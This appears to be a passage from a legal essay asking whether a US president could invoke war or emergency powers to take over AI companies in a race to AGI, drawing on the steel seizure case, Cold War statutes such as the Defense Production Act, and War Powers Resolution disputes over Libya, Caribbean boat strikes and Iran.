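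Vinson's opinion would be the most useful one to a president who wanted to take over AI companies, because he counted rivalry with the Soviet Union as part of the emergency. But he never said the rivalry alone would have been enough. He also relied on soldiers' use of the steel in ammunition, treaties the Senate had approved and spending Congress had voted for, and he stressed that the entire basic steel industry would have closed. He wrote that the case did not require the Court to consider the seizure of "even a single industrial plant", so his reasoning might not cover a president who took the data centers of one uncooperative company.

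### What follows for a rivalry

Truman had no power to seize the steel mills even during a war with more than 100,000 casualties, so a president should have even less power during a rivalry without fighting. Jackson's opinion supports this inference well, since he assumed that there was a war and still found no power to seize the industries supplying it. He also went beyond the labor dispute before him, denying that a president may take property without support in law merely because it is important "or even essential" to the armed forces. That rule could apply to an AI model even if it were essential to the military.

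The inference is weaker as a prediction of what the Court would do, because the justices relied heavily on Congress's refusal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants. While writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes that year, Congress considered allowing seizures to prevent dangerous strikes, but the House defeated one such amendment by more than three to one. The Act instead allowed a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute was still unsettled after that, the president had to report to Congress, which could then decide what to do. Truman had vetoed the Act, and he chose not to use it. His lawyers argued that referring the dispute to the wage board had already delayed the strike for 99 days, but this did not address Congress's refusal to permit seizure. Frankfurter thought Congress had forbidden it as clearly as if it had written "You may not seize" into the law.

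The vote could have been much closer if Congress had not refused in 1947 to authorize such seizures. Vinson, Reed, Minton and Clark accepted that a president has some power to act in a grave emergency without a statute. Burton left the question open for an invasion or total war. Frankfurter declined to say what would happen if there were no legislation on the subject, or if a president seized property for a short, fixed period that would end unless Congress approved. Only Black, Douglas and Jackson clearly ruled out a seizure without authority from Congress. A president whose emergency Congress had never addressed would therefore have a better case than Truman had.

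Clark's test, which depends on how grave the situation is, also does not mention fighting. A president might therefore say that losing the race to AGI would be graver than losing Korea. This is a fair reading of Clark, but it leaves the president with two problems. First, Truman's lawyers could show that a halt in steel production would quickly affect ammunition for troops already in combat, and their opponents did not dispute it. The danger of coming second in AI rests on forecasts, which a company fighting a seizure would certainly dispute. Vinson himself assumed, without deciding, that judges could examine whether an emergency really existed. Second, Truman had only hours to act before a threatened strike, whereas a technological race goes on for years and gives Congress many chances to vote.

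Congress may also have set a procedure for seizing plants. Clark faulted Truman for ignoring a 1948 law that let the president seize a plant whose owner failed to fill an order for the armed forces. Section 4882 gives presidents a similar power in wartime or when war is imminent.

The decision is less useful as a guide to when a war exists. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown 'Gloss' Idea* (2026), by the former Army lawyer Franklin Rosenblatt, notes that the case concerned Truman's efforts to sustain the war, not his decision to enter it. Some defenders of presidential power treat the case as being only about private property. Devins and Fisher think that its timing mattered too. By 1952 the war had reached a stalemate and Truman was deeply unpopular. They suggest that the judges might have avoided a ruling if the same case had arrived in late 1950,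 when Congress and the public supported him. A president who seized AI companies in the first weeks of a crisis, with the public behind him, might therefore find the courts more patient than Truman did.

### Where Korea did count as a war

Because the Supreme Court left the legal status of the fighting in Korea open, government lawyers and other courts had to settle it for their own purposes. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the executive branch, used Korea to justify later military action. In 1970 its head, William Rehnquist, called Korea the "high water mark" of executive action without express approval from Congress. Dudziak criticizes him for counting the two world wars as all-out because Congress had declared them, and Korea as limited, whatever the conditions on the battlefield. In 2014, however, OLC took no position on whether Korea had been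 small enough for a president to fight without Congress.

Military judges had the narrower task of deciding whether Korea was a war under the military code. A soldier who went absent without leave normally could not be tried after two years, but there was no time limit if he left "in time of war". Other offenses carried heavier penalties in wartime. In *United States v. Bancroft* (1953), the highest military court held that Korea was a war for these purposes, even without a declaration, because of the nature of the conflict and how the two sides were fighting it. The encyclopedia entry *State of War* records the same result for Vietnam.

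Yet the same court refused to apply this reading to Averette, a civilian who worked at Camp Davies, an American army installation in Vietnam. The military wanted to try him under a provision covering civilians accompanying the forces "in time of war". The government's side cited *Bancroft* and *Bas v. Tingy* to show that undeclared wars counted. The United States Court of Military Appeals (1970) replied that none of those cases concerned military trials of civilians, and held that such trials required a war formally declared by Congress.

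The wording was the same in both cases, and Vietnam was no less violent than Korea, but calling the conflict a war had different effects. In *Bancroft* it made military discipline stricter for people already subject to it, while in *Averette* it would have taken a civilian out of the ordinary courts. A president who used the word to gain control of private companies would be seeking something closer to the effect in *Averette*.

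Judges also had to interpret the word "war" in life insurance policies, many of which limited what the insurer owed for a death in war. Because these cases concerned private contracts, a court could find that a soldier had died in a war without deciding whether the president had been entitled to send him there. Courts split over Korea, but a 1952 survey cited by Dudziak found that the "weight of authority" treated the conflict as a war. The question arose again over Vietnam, and in 1974 a Utah court drew on the steel case in deciding whether that conflict was a war for insurance purposes.

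None of these courts found that a war existed without fighting, and some found that a war had ended when the fighting stopped. An armistice stopped the combat in Korea on July 27, 1953, but there was no peace treaty, and the two armies still faced each other across a fortified line. In *United States v. Sanders* (1956), the military court nevertheless reasoned that if a "time of war" depends on actual hostilities, it ends when they do. *United States v. Robertson* contrasts the Korean armistice with the armistice of 1918, which did not bring legal peace because Congress had formally declared war.

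Even a declaration of war did not always determine whether the law treated a period as wartime. In *Lee v. Madigan* (1959), the Supreme Court considered an offense from June 1949, when the Cold War was well under way and the United States was still formally at war with Germany and Japan. The fighting with both countries had ended years earlier, and according to *State of War*, the Court held that the date fell in a "time of peace" under the military law in question.

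## The Cold War: atomic monopoly, Sputnik and a standing emergency

The Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until about 1990, is the closest precedent for a race to AGI. The two countries never went to war with each other, but for decades each feared that the other would gain a decisive lead in nuclear weapons or rockets. Acting almost entirely under laws passed by Congress, the American government took control of one new technology, spent heavily on others and gained lasting powers over private industry.

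### A government monopoly on atomic energy

In the summer of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and Congress had to decide who would control them. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member commission, which the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission became the "exclusive owner" of all plants that produced fissionable material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium in bombs. The only exceptions were research facilities too small to produce enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. Private owners lost any fissionable material they had or later produced, and the government had to compensate them.

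The commission also controlled knowledge. Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and it gave inventors 60 days to report new discoveries of this kind. It restricted all data on how to make the weapons or the material, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. A Congress that wanted a government monopoly on advanced AI could write a similar law that covered computing chips instead of plutonium and trained model files instead of bomb designs.

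The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president decide how much fissionable material to produce each year and whether to make bombs. Congress granted these powers, and none of them depended on a war or an emergency. The country was still formally at war with Germany and Japan when the act became law in August 1946, but Congress did not make the government's monopoly end with that war. It wrote that nobody could yet determine how atomic energy would affect society and that it expected to revise the law. It did so in 1954, when it allowed private companies to own reactors under license.

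The 1946 act is good evidence that Congress has the power to create a government monopoly, but weaker evidence that it would use that power on AI. The Army had run the wartime bomb project, so the government already owned nearly all the plants. The act mainly transferred them to civilian control and took very little from private owners. Private companies built today's AI industry, and a law that took it over would require enormous compensation and meet far more resistance.

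### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded South Korea. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) traces the act to the laws that organized American industry for the Second World War and notes that its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. The original act had seven parts, or titles, and three are still in force.

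| Title | What it covered in 1950 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority for defense contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities | In force |
| II | Government seizure of property needed for defense | Expired in 1953 |
| III | Loans, guarantees and purchases to expand production | In force |
| IV to VI | Prices and wages, labor disputes, credit | Lapsed by 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, enforcement and general provisions | In force, with additions |

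Title II allowed a president to take equipment, materials and the facilities needed to produce them. The president first had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. The owner was entitled to compensation. Truman did not use Title II when he seized the steel mills, though it was in force. His lawyers told the Supreme Court that the title's procedure for taking real estate was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Justice Hugo Black quoted the phrase in his opinion for the Court, which ruled against the government.

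Congress let Title II expire in June 1953, so a president can no longer use the act to take over a plant in this way. Under Title I, the government can still force a company to accept its orders and fill them before any others. According to Baker, the Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year. The power to "allocate" facilities is potentially much broader, and Baker expects disputes about its limits, but the act has led to surprisingly little litigation since the 1950s.

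The president can issue an order under Title I without a war or a declared emergency, as long as the president considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that there is no other way to meet the need. A president who wanted computing power for the military could therefore start with this act without claiming that a rivalry was a war. Officials threatened to use the act against an AI company in 2026. Congress keeps some control because most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Baker counted 53 renewals by 2021.

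### The response to Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in both science and defense. People now fear something similar from a Chinese lead in AI. President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress for legislation rather than declaring a new emergency or claiming any war powers over industry.

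Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower had signed two major laws. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of July 1958 created NASA as a civilian agency and left weapons and military operations in space to the Defense Department. The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress cited a "present emergency" in the education act, but the phrase did not activate any standby powers. The act offered money that schools and students could refuse, and it barred federal officials from controlling what schools taught.

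Eisenhower could do some things without new legislation, because a president may direct how the executive branch organizes its work. In February 1958 the Defense Department used an internal directive to set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency. But the agency could spend only what Congress provided, and it had no authority over private companies beyond the contracts they chose to sign.

### Preparing for a war that has not started

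Congress can use its war powers in peacetime to prepare for a future war. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the Wilson Dam, on the Tennessee River in Alabama. Congress had authorized the dam in June 1916, ten months before the United States entered the First World War, so that the government could produce nitrates for explosives. Workers finished it in 1926, long after the war. By 1934 a federal agency was selling the dam's electricity to the Alabama Power Company and had agreed to buy some of the company's power lines. A group of shareholders sued to cancel the contract, arguing that the government had no constitutional authority to make it.

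Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes found that Congress could build the dam under its war powers and its power to improve navigation. Although the government had no plan to make war materials there in peacetime, Hughes agreed with the trial judge that a working plant and a secure supply of electricity "in the event of war" were "national defense assets". The same reasoning would allow Congress to build government data centers to prepare for a possible war with China. Because Hughes relied on both powers, the case does not establish how much the war powers alone would have allowed. He also warned that Congress may not use its powers as a pretext for goals that the Constitution leaves to others.

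The case is little help to a president acting without Congress. President Woodrow Wilson could choose the site for the dam and acquire the land, by compulsion if necessary, because the 1916 act authorized him to. Article I gives Congress the powers to raise armies and provide a navy, which justify this kind of preparation. A president who took over a private data center to prepare for a war would need a similar statute, even if the preparation was wise.

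### The judges' warnings

Congress can also use its war powers after the fighting has stopped. In 1947 it limited certain rent increases to 15 percent, and a landlord named Cloyd Miller demanded 40 and 60 percent. The Supreme Court ruled against him the next year in *Woods v. Miller*. Justice William Douglas reasoned that the war had helped cause the housing shortage, by diverting building materials and then sending millions of veterans home at once, so Congress could still address it. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) ask whether Congress could have used the war power this way during the Cold War. Douglas's argument would be difficult to extend that far, because it depends on harm from a war that had taken place. The argument from *Ashwander* would work better, since Congress can prepare for a war that never comes.

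Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but he was uneasy about the "vague, undefined and undefinable" war power. He called it "the most dangerous one to free government in the whole catalogue of powers". He wrote that governments usually invoke it in haste, when patriotic feeling makes moderation unpopular, and that judges interpret it under the same pressures. Jackson wanted courts to be especially careful when the government used it to justify measures that affected people's liberty, property or economic life but had only an indirect effect on the conduct of a war.

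He also rejected the argument that the power lasts as long as the effects of a war, since it would then be "as permanent as the war debts". He accepted the rent law because American armies were still abroad and the country had not made peace with its main enemies. An AI race would be a harder case for Jackson because it has no battles to mark the start of the power and no peace treaty that could end it.

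Jackson's warning was about Congress, whose war powers over the economy are much stronger than the president's. The Court's decision in *United States v. Robel* (1967) was also about Congress's war powers. Robel was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard and a member of the Communist Party. A 1950 law, passed over Truman's veto, barred members of certain communist organizations from working at any place the secretary of defense designated a "defense facility". The secretary designated the shipyard in August 1962, and prosecutors charged Robel the following year. He faced up to five years in prison for keeping his job. After his arrest and release, he went straight back to work at the shipyard.

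The government defended the law as an exercise of Congress's war power. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that the phrase "war power" was not a "talismanic incantation" that could justify any use of the power. He wrote that national defense includes defending the liberties that make the country worth defending. The Supreme Court struck down this part of the law because it punished people for party membership alone, even if they did not know of the party's unlawful aims or did not hold sensitive jobs. Warren left Congress free to pass a narrower law to keep likely saboteurs out of sensitive jobs.

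*Robel* would limit even a statute on AI security, such as one that barred anyone with any tie to a Chinese organization from working at an AI company. It would be less useful to a company trying to keep its data centers, because the decision rested on freedom of association, not property rights.

### An emergency that lasted almost 28 years

Truman came closest to making the rivalry itself a legal trigger in December 1950, after China had entered the Korean War and driven American troops back. In his *Radio and Television Report to the American People on the National Emergency* (1950), broadcast on the evening of December 15, he told the country that it was in great danger and blamed "the rulers of the Soviet Union". The next morning he signed Proclamation 2914, which declared a national emergency.

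In the proclamation, Truman cited "recent events in Korea and elsewhere" and declared that the goal of the forces behind them was "world conquest by communist imperialism", but he did not name the Soviet Union. He warned that if they succeeded, Americans would lose their freedom of worship and speech, their right to bargain collectively and their right to run their own businesses. He called for stronger military and civilian defenses as soon as possible. He did not cite any statute or say which powers he intended to use.

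At first the declaration added little to these powers. The Charlotte News (1950) reported that officials described it as mainly a rallying cry. It did activate some dormant laws, including broad powers to take back airfields and factories the government had built during the Second World War. But *President Proclaims a National Emergency* (The New York Times, 1950) reported that the Defense Production Act had already given Truman the most important powers for mobilizing industry.

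Truman had justified the emergency by the ambitions of world communism as well as by the fighting in Korea, so the end of the fighting did not remove his justification. In April 1952, when the peace treaty with Japan took effect, he ended the emergencies that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1939 and 1941 but expressly kept his own. After the Korean armistice of 1953, presidents still left Truman's emergency in place. In *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency attributed this mainly to the atmosphere of the Cold War, in which people had come to accept the threat of fighting as part of everyday life.

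Later presidents used Truman's emergency for purposes that had little to do with Korea. The 1963 regulations that put the Cuba embargo into effect depended on it. In January 1968 President Lyndon Johnson used emergency powers to restrict American investment abroad because too much money was leaving the country, according to the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976). A president could therefore keep a national emergency in force for decades on the basis of a rivalry, and use it against economic problems that Truman had not mentioned. In each case, however, the president used a power that Congress had granted by statute.

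### The Senate counts the powers

Senators began to look into these powers because the Vietnam War and the American attack on Cambodia in 1970 had shown how easily a president could fight without a declaration of war. When the committee started work in January 1973, its investigators knew of only Truman's emergency and at least 200 powers it gave presidents. They soon found three more emergencies in force. Roosevelt had declared one during the banking crisis of 1933, and Richard Nixon had declared the others over a postal strike in 1970 and a monetary crisis in 1971.

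Nobody in the government had a complete list of the powers that these declarations had activated. Making one by hand would have meant reading 86 volumes of statutes, so the staff used a copy of the U.S. Code that the Air Force had put on computer tape at a base in Colorado. They searched it for phrases such as "national emergency", "war" and "invasion", then sorted the several thousand results and checked them against the original laws. They identified 470 provisions.

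Under these laws a president could seize property, control transport and communications, and organize the means of production. One law allowed the president to close facilities for wire communication. Another let the president declare any part of the United States a military zone and have people jailed for up to a year for violating an executive order there. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency concluded that the powers together gave a president "enough authority to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes".

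In its final report of 1976, the committee put much of the blame on Congress, which had handed over these powers one at a time without considering their combined effect. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act that September. Powers that presidents held because of the old emergencies ended on September 14, 1978, although Congress made exceptions that allowed the embargo on Cuba to continue. The act also required a president to specifically declare any new emergency before using powers that depend on one.

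The reform left unchanged some laws that a president might use in a technological rivalry. According to a document in the Ford Library, the act left statutes such as the Defense Production Act alone because they do not require a declared emergency.

### Would presidents have acted alone?

A defender of presidential power could object that Cold War presidents relied on statutes because Congress gave them what they wanted. If so, that reliance does not show that they thought they lacked the power to act alone, or that they would have accepted a refusal from Congress.

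Considerable evidence supports the first part of this. Congress quickly passed laws on atomic energy, defense production and education, and in the law that Robel broke it went further than Truman wanted. The habit was older than the Cold War. In his 1933 inaugural address, Roosevelt said he would ask Congress for as much power to fight the depression as a president would need if a foreign enemy had invaded. He then closed the banks under a law written for wartime and asked Congress to approve the closure. The House passed his banking bill after 38 minutes of debate, without having seen the text, and its speaker compared the depression to a war.

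Roosevelt is the clearest case of a president using the language of war for a crisis without fighting, but he did not claim that the comparison gave him war powers. He said he would ask Congress for them, and Congress amended the wartime law so that presidents could also use it in a declared emergency.

The objection is weaker where Congress was less cooperative. Truman was clearly willing to act alone, since he seized the steel mills even though Congress had refused to authorize such seizures. The U.S. Supreme Court emphasized that refusal when it stopped him, but Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, counted the Soviet threat as part of the emergency.

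Truman had more success when the dispute was about troops. In 1951 he claimed that as commander in chief he could send them anywhere in the world, and he planned to send 100,000 to Western Europe to deter the Soviet Union. Senators considered a resolution telling him to wait until Congress had set a policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two sides settled on a resolution that approved the transfer but called for authorization from Congress before he sent more than four divisions. The episode supports a president's claim to move forces during a rivalry but not to take over companies at home, and even on troops the Senate did not accept all of Truman's claim.

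One seizure case is not enough to show what every Cold War president believed, so the objection may be right about their motives. But a president in an AI race would still have a weak legal argument, because if Cold War presidents never needed to take over an industry on their own authority, they left no long practice to cite. The only prominent example is the steel seizure, and Truman lost that case in court.

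## Libya, the Caribbean boats and Iran: what counts as hostilities

The wars in Vietnam and Cambodia led Congress to limit presidents' military powers as well as their emergency powers. In 1973 it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto. A House committee wrote at the time that "hostilities", which start the law's 60-day limit, could exist before anyone had fired a shot. None of the judges in the earlier cases went that far, so a president who wanted to treat the AI race as a conflict might cite the committee for support.

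### How the War Powers Resolution works

A president who sends armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, without authorization from Congress must report this to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then stop using the forces within 60 days, unless Congress declares war or specifically authorizes the operation. A president who certifies that the troops need more time to withdraw safely can take up to 30 extra days. The limit applies even if Congress does not vote. A president cannot avoid it by failing to report, because the 60 days begin no later than the date the report is due, as Anderson explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (2026).

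Presidents must also report sending troops equipped for combat into a foreign country, or substantially enlarging a force already there, but these reports do not start the 60-day limit. Some administrations have taken advantage of this difference by telling Congress that a report was "consistent with" the Resolution without saying which requirement it met, then arguing later that it had not started the limit.

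The 1973 law also let Congress order forces home by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot bind the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Most lawyers now doubt that a concurrent resolution has legal force. Congress responded by creating a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which a president can veto. *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (Just Security, 2026) calls the result an inversion of the Constitution, because opponents now need two-thirds of both houses to stop a war that the president should have needed a majority in Congress to start.

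### The definitions of 1973 and 1975

Congress did not define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained the word in its 1973 report, which Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* quotes. A subcommittee had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered the new word somewhat broader. The committee said hostilities included fighting and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired", as long as there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". It took "imminent hostilities" to cover situations with a clear potential for such a confrontation.

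In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition, which later administrations have often repeated. Under this definition, forces are in hostilities when they are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Hostilities are imminent when hostile fire poses a serious risk to American forces.

The two definitions sometimes lead to the same result. If American and Chinese warships confronted each other and seemed likely to start shooting, the House committee would have called this hostilities and the legal adviser would have called it imminent hostilities, and either would start the 60 days. The definitions differ more when Americans attack people who cannot hit back, or when a standoff is tense but hostile fire is not yet a serious risk.

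Just Security argues that the House report should count for more than the letter, because the report came from the Congress that wrote the law, while the letter came two years later from the branch that the law restrains. This is a good argument, but members of Congress voted on the law's text, not on the committee's report. Just Security concedes that Congress's position would have been much stronger if it had put the definition in the Resolution. Courts have not settled the matter. According to Anderson, judges dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit without ruling on the merits, so each administration has been free to apply its own reading.

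### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 the United States joined a bombing campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, and NATO soon took command. President Barack Obama reported the operation to Congress but did not get authorization for it. As the 60 days ran out, his lawyers disagreed about whether he had to stop. The Justice Department's OLC had already found, under a separate test, that the campaign was too small to be a war in the constitutional sense, but it thought the 60-day limit still applied. Obama sided with the lawyers who thought the operation no longer amounted to hostilities.

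Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before Congress in June. He did not challenge the constitutionality of the Resolution. Instead he relied on four features of the operation:

- The mission was limited. American forces were supporting NATO in carrying out a United Nations Security Council resolution.
- American forces faced little danger. There were no ground troops, and Libya posed no effective threat to the aircraft.
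- The absence of ground troops also made escalation unlikely.
- The military means were limited. American forces struck air defenses when necessary and occasionally used drones against other targets.

By this reasoning, a bombing campaign can fall outside the law if it is small enough and poses little enough risk to the side doing the bombing. Many members of Congress from both parties rejected this argument. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by the Democrat John Kerry, approved language declaring that the American operations in Libya, which it described as including intelligence and logistical support, were hostilities. Republican House Speaker John Boehner told Obama that he would violate the Resolution unless he obtained authorization or withdrew. Some House Republicans, including Kristi Noem, who later joined President Donald Trump's cabinet, voted for a measure ordering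 Obama to end the operation. The measure failed, and the campaign continued until Gaddafi's death in October.

### The boat strikes, from 2025

Trump's lawyers went further than Koh. On September 2, 2025, American forces began to attack boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the Pacific. Trump reported the first strike on September 4, so the 60 days ended on November 3. By then the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, according to Just Security.

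As the deadline approached, the head of OLC reportedly told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official told the *Washington Post* that, even on its broadest reading, the Resolution covered only operations that put American service members "in harm's way". Most of the strikes came from drones launched from ships that were too far away for the people on the boats to threaten anyone aboard.

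Danger to American forces was only one of Koh's four factors, but it seems to have been almost the whole argument here. On this theory, the more one-sided an attack is, the less likely the law is to apply. The law would not cover many US drone and long-range missile strikes, and probably would not cover most cyber operations.

Just Security replies that Congress passed the Resolution the same year it tried to stop Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so it can hardly have meant to exclude air strikes. A defender could answer that anti-aircraft fire can bring down a bomber and its crew, whereas a drone has no crew. But presidents have also reported hostilities after attacks that put no crew at risk. Bill Clinton did so after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, as did Trump after his strikes on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018.

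Trump's report of September 4 is just as difficult for the administration to explain. He had not sent troops equipped for combat into another country or enlarged a force already there, so the first strike required a report only if it involved hostilities. The later strikes were of the same kind. The administration's claim to be in an armed conflict with the cartels does not help it, because the House committee regarded "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict".

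These objections have had little practical effect. The Senate rejected a joint resolution to block further strikes in the Caribbean. By late September 2026 the military had killed at least 231 people in 69 strikes, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026). The strikes continued into October.

### Iran, 2026

The war with Iran was too large for Trump to make a similar argument that there were no hostilities. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, and by early May the war had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran. Trump sent Congress his report on March 2, which made May 1 the deadline. He argued instead that the hostilities had ended.

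Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire on April 7 and then extended it. On April 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the 60-day clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire, PBS reported. The next day, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been "no exchange of fire" with Iran since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". He also acknowledged that they had begun on February 28. Presidents usually avoid acknowledging that hostilities have begun because doing so confirms that the 60 days have started.

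However, the U.S. Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13. On April 19 a destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable it, and marines descended from helicopters to seize it. In the *Prize Cases*, the Supreme Court treated Abraham Lincoln's blockade as conclusive evidence of a war, and OLC called a blockade "a belligerent act" during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John Kennedy's administration called its naval operation around Cuba a "quarantine" because it understood the legal significance of the word "blockade".

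Anderson notes that the Resolution does not require an exchange of fire, because the 60-day limit also applies when hostilities are imminent. Trump had repeatedly threatened to resume the bombing, and he wrote in the same letter that the threat from Iran to American forces "remains significant". Under the executive branch's own 1975 definition, a serious risk from hostile fire is enough to make hostilities imminent. The objection is strong because it does not depend on the House report or on the legal status of blockades.

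Within days the claim about the ceasefire became even harder to defend. On May 4 the Navy began an operation to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six Iranian speedboats. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire, but he said all of this fell below the threshold of "major combat operations". Hegseth called the new operation "separate and distinct" from the war, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio stressed that Americans would shoot only if shot at first.

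The administration had precedents for both claims. Ronald Reagan treated clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own 60-day limit. Joe Biden did the same with strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing". The claim that defensive operations do not count goes back to a 1980 OLC opinion, and Biden's administration relied on it when fighting the Houthis in Yemen. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) summarizes a discussion in which Finucane argued that this claim fit neither the law nor the facts. Earlier presidents who divided a conflict into separate incidents usually filed a new report after each one. Anderson found no public sign that Trump had done so for the blockade, the ship seizure or the Hormuz operation.

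Trump also said on May 1 that making him seek approval after 60 days would be "totally unconstitutional", but he did not include this argument in his letter. Nixon made a similar argument in 1973, but OLC accepted in 1980 that Congress can generally impose such a limit.

### What Congress and the courts did about Iran

The 60-day limit changed some votes but did not stop the war. Republican Senator Susan Collins, who had voted against earlier attempts to stop the war, supported one on April 30 because the deadline was about to pass. It failed 47 to 50. On May 19 the Senate voted 50 to 47 to advance a similar measure, according to Anderson's *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026).

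In June both houses passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran, the first time they had successfully used this part of the 1973 law. Representative Gregory Meeks, who introduced the measure, insisted that it was binding. The administration replied that there were no current hostilities to end, CBS News reported. Trump had used the same argument to avoid the deadline, and now he could also use it to disregard the resolution.

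Less than a month later, Trump resumed bombing Iran. *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) describes a July 10 letter in which Trump reported that hostilities had resumed three days earlier. He blamed the resumption on Iranian attacks on commercial ships, which he said violated a memorandum the two countries had signed in June. His administration regarded the letter as starting a new 60-day period.

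Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) argues that this put Trump in Justice Robert Jackson's third category, where a president has the least power. The June resolution is good evidence of what Congress wanted, even if it has no legal force under *Chadha*. But in late July the House passed another resolution to halt the war while the Senate rejected a similar one, according to the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). A government lawyer could now argue that Congress was divided over the renewed fighting.

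The conflict continued after the second 60-day period ended in early September. Later that month an advocacy group, the National Iranian American Council Action, sued Trump over the lack of congressional authorization, as Gardenswartz reports in *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* (2026). In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first, and the blockade remained in place, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

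Anyone who sues over a war must show a concrete injury, and judges usually consider a general objection to the war insufficient. Service members facing deployment have the best claim, but few want to risk their careers. Finucane suggested that the blockade might produce a new version of the *Prize Cases* if the government asked an American court to let it keep a captured ship. By late May the government had avoided doing so, and it had sent the crew of the ship seized in April home through Pakistan.

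Anderson nevertheless thinks the Resolution has some effect, because presidents adjust their operations and legal arguments to appear to comply, partly to avoid a court ruling on the question. They also need Congress to fund a long war, and a missed deadline gives members of the president's own party a reason to object. This seems to describe Trump's conduct in May, when he claimed that the hostilities had ended instead of ignoring the law. But he was still able to resume the war after both houses had told him to stop.

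### Whether a rivalry could count as hostilities

The House committee's definition is probably the best official text for a president who wants to say that a conflict can exist without fighting, but it does not describe the AI race well. The Resolution applies when a president sends the *armed forces* into a situation, whereas engineers and private data centers do most of the work in a race to AGI. The definition also requires a clear and present danger of armed conflict. The Cuban missile crisis would have met this condition, because American warships were waiting to intercept Soviet ships and a mistake at sea could have started a war. The rocket race after Sputnik would not have met it, even though many Americans considered it just as important.

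The law's test for imminent hostilities is stricter than the committee's description. It requires that "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances". Two rival nuclear powers arguably always fit the committee's description, because they always have a clear potential for confrontation. But if that were enough, the 60-day limit could apply to American troops stationed near almost any hostile country, including those who have been in South Korea since the armistice of 1953.

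The Trump administration has come close to treating a long rivalry as a single conflict. Tess Bridgeman and Oona Hathaway, quoted in Just Security, accused it of arguing that the United States had been in hostilities with Iran since 1979 while denying that any hostilities existed in the spring of 2026. But Iran and the militias it supports had repeatedly attacked American forces over those decades, whereas the United States and China have no comparable record of violence over AI.

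Even if the AI race met the 1973 definition of hostilities, the War Powers Resolution would give the president no new powers. The president would have to report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the armed forces from the confrontation within 60 days. The Resolution contains no power to seize a plant, direct a company or restrict trade. Under section 8(d), it also doesn't expand the president's authority to send forces into hostilities. The only situation Congress listed in which the president could send them without its approval is a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces.

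Presidents have therefore argued for a narrow reading of "hostilities". In Libya, the Caribbean and Iran, their lawyers denied that air strikes, drone attacks and a naval blockade met the definition. A president who called an AI race "hostilities" would abandon a position the executive branch has defended since 1975 and set a deadline for any military operation connected with the race.

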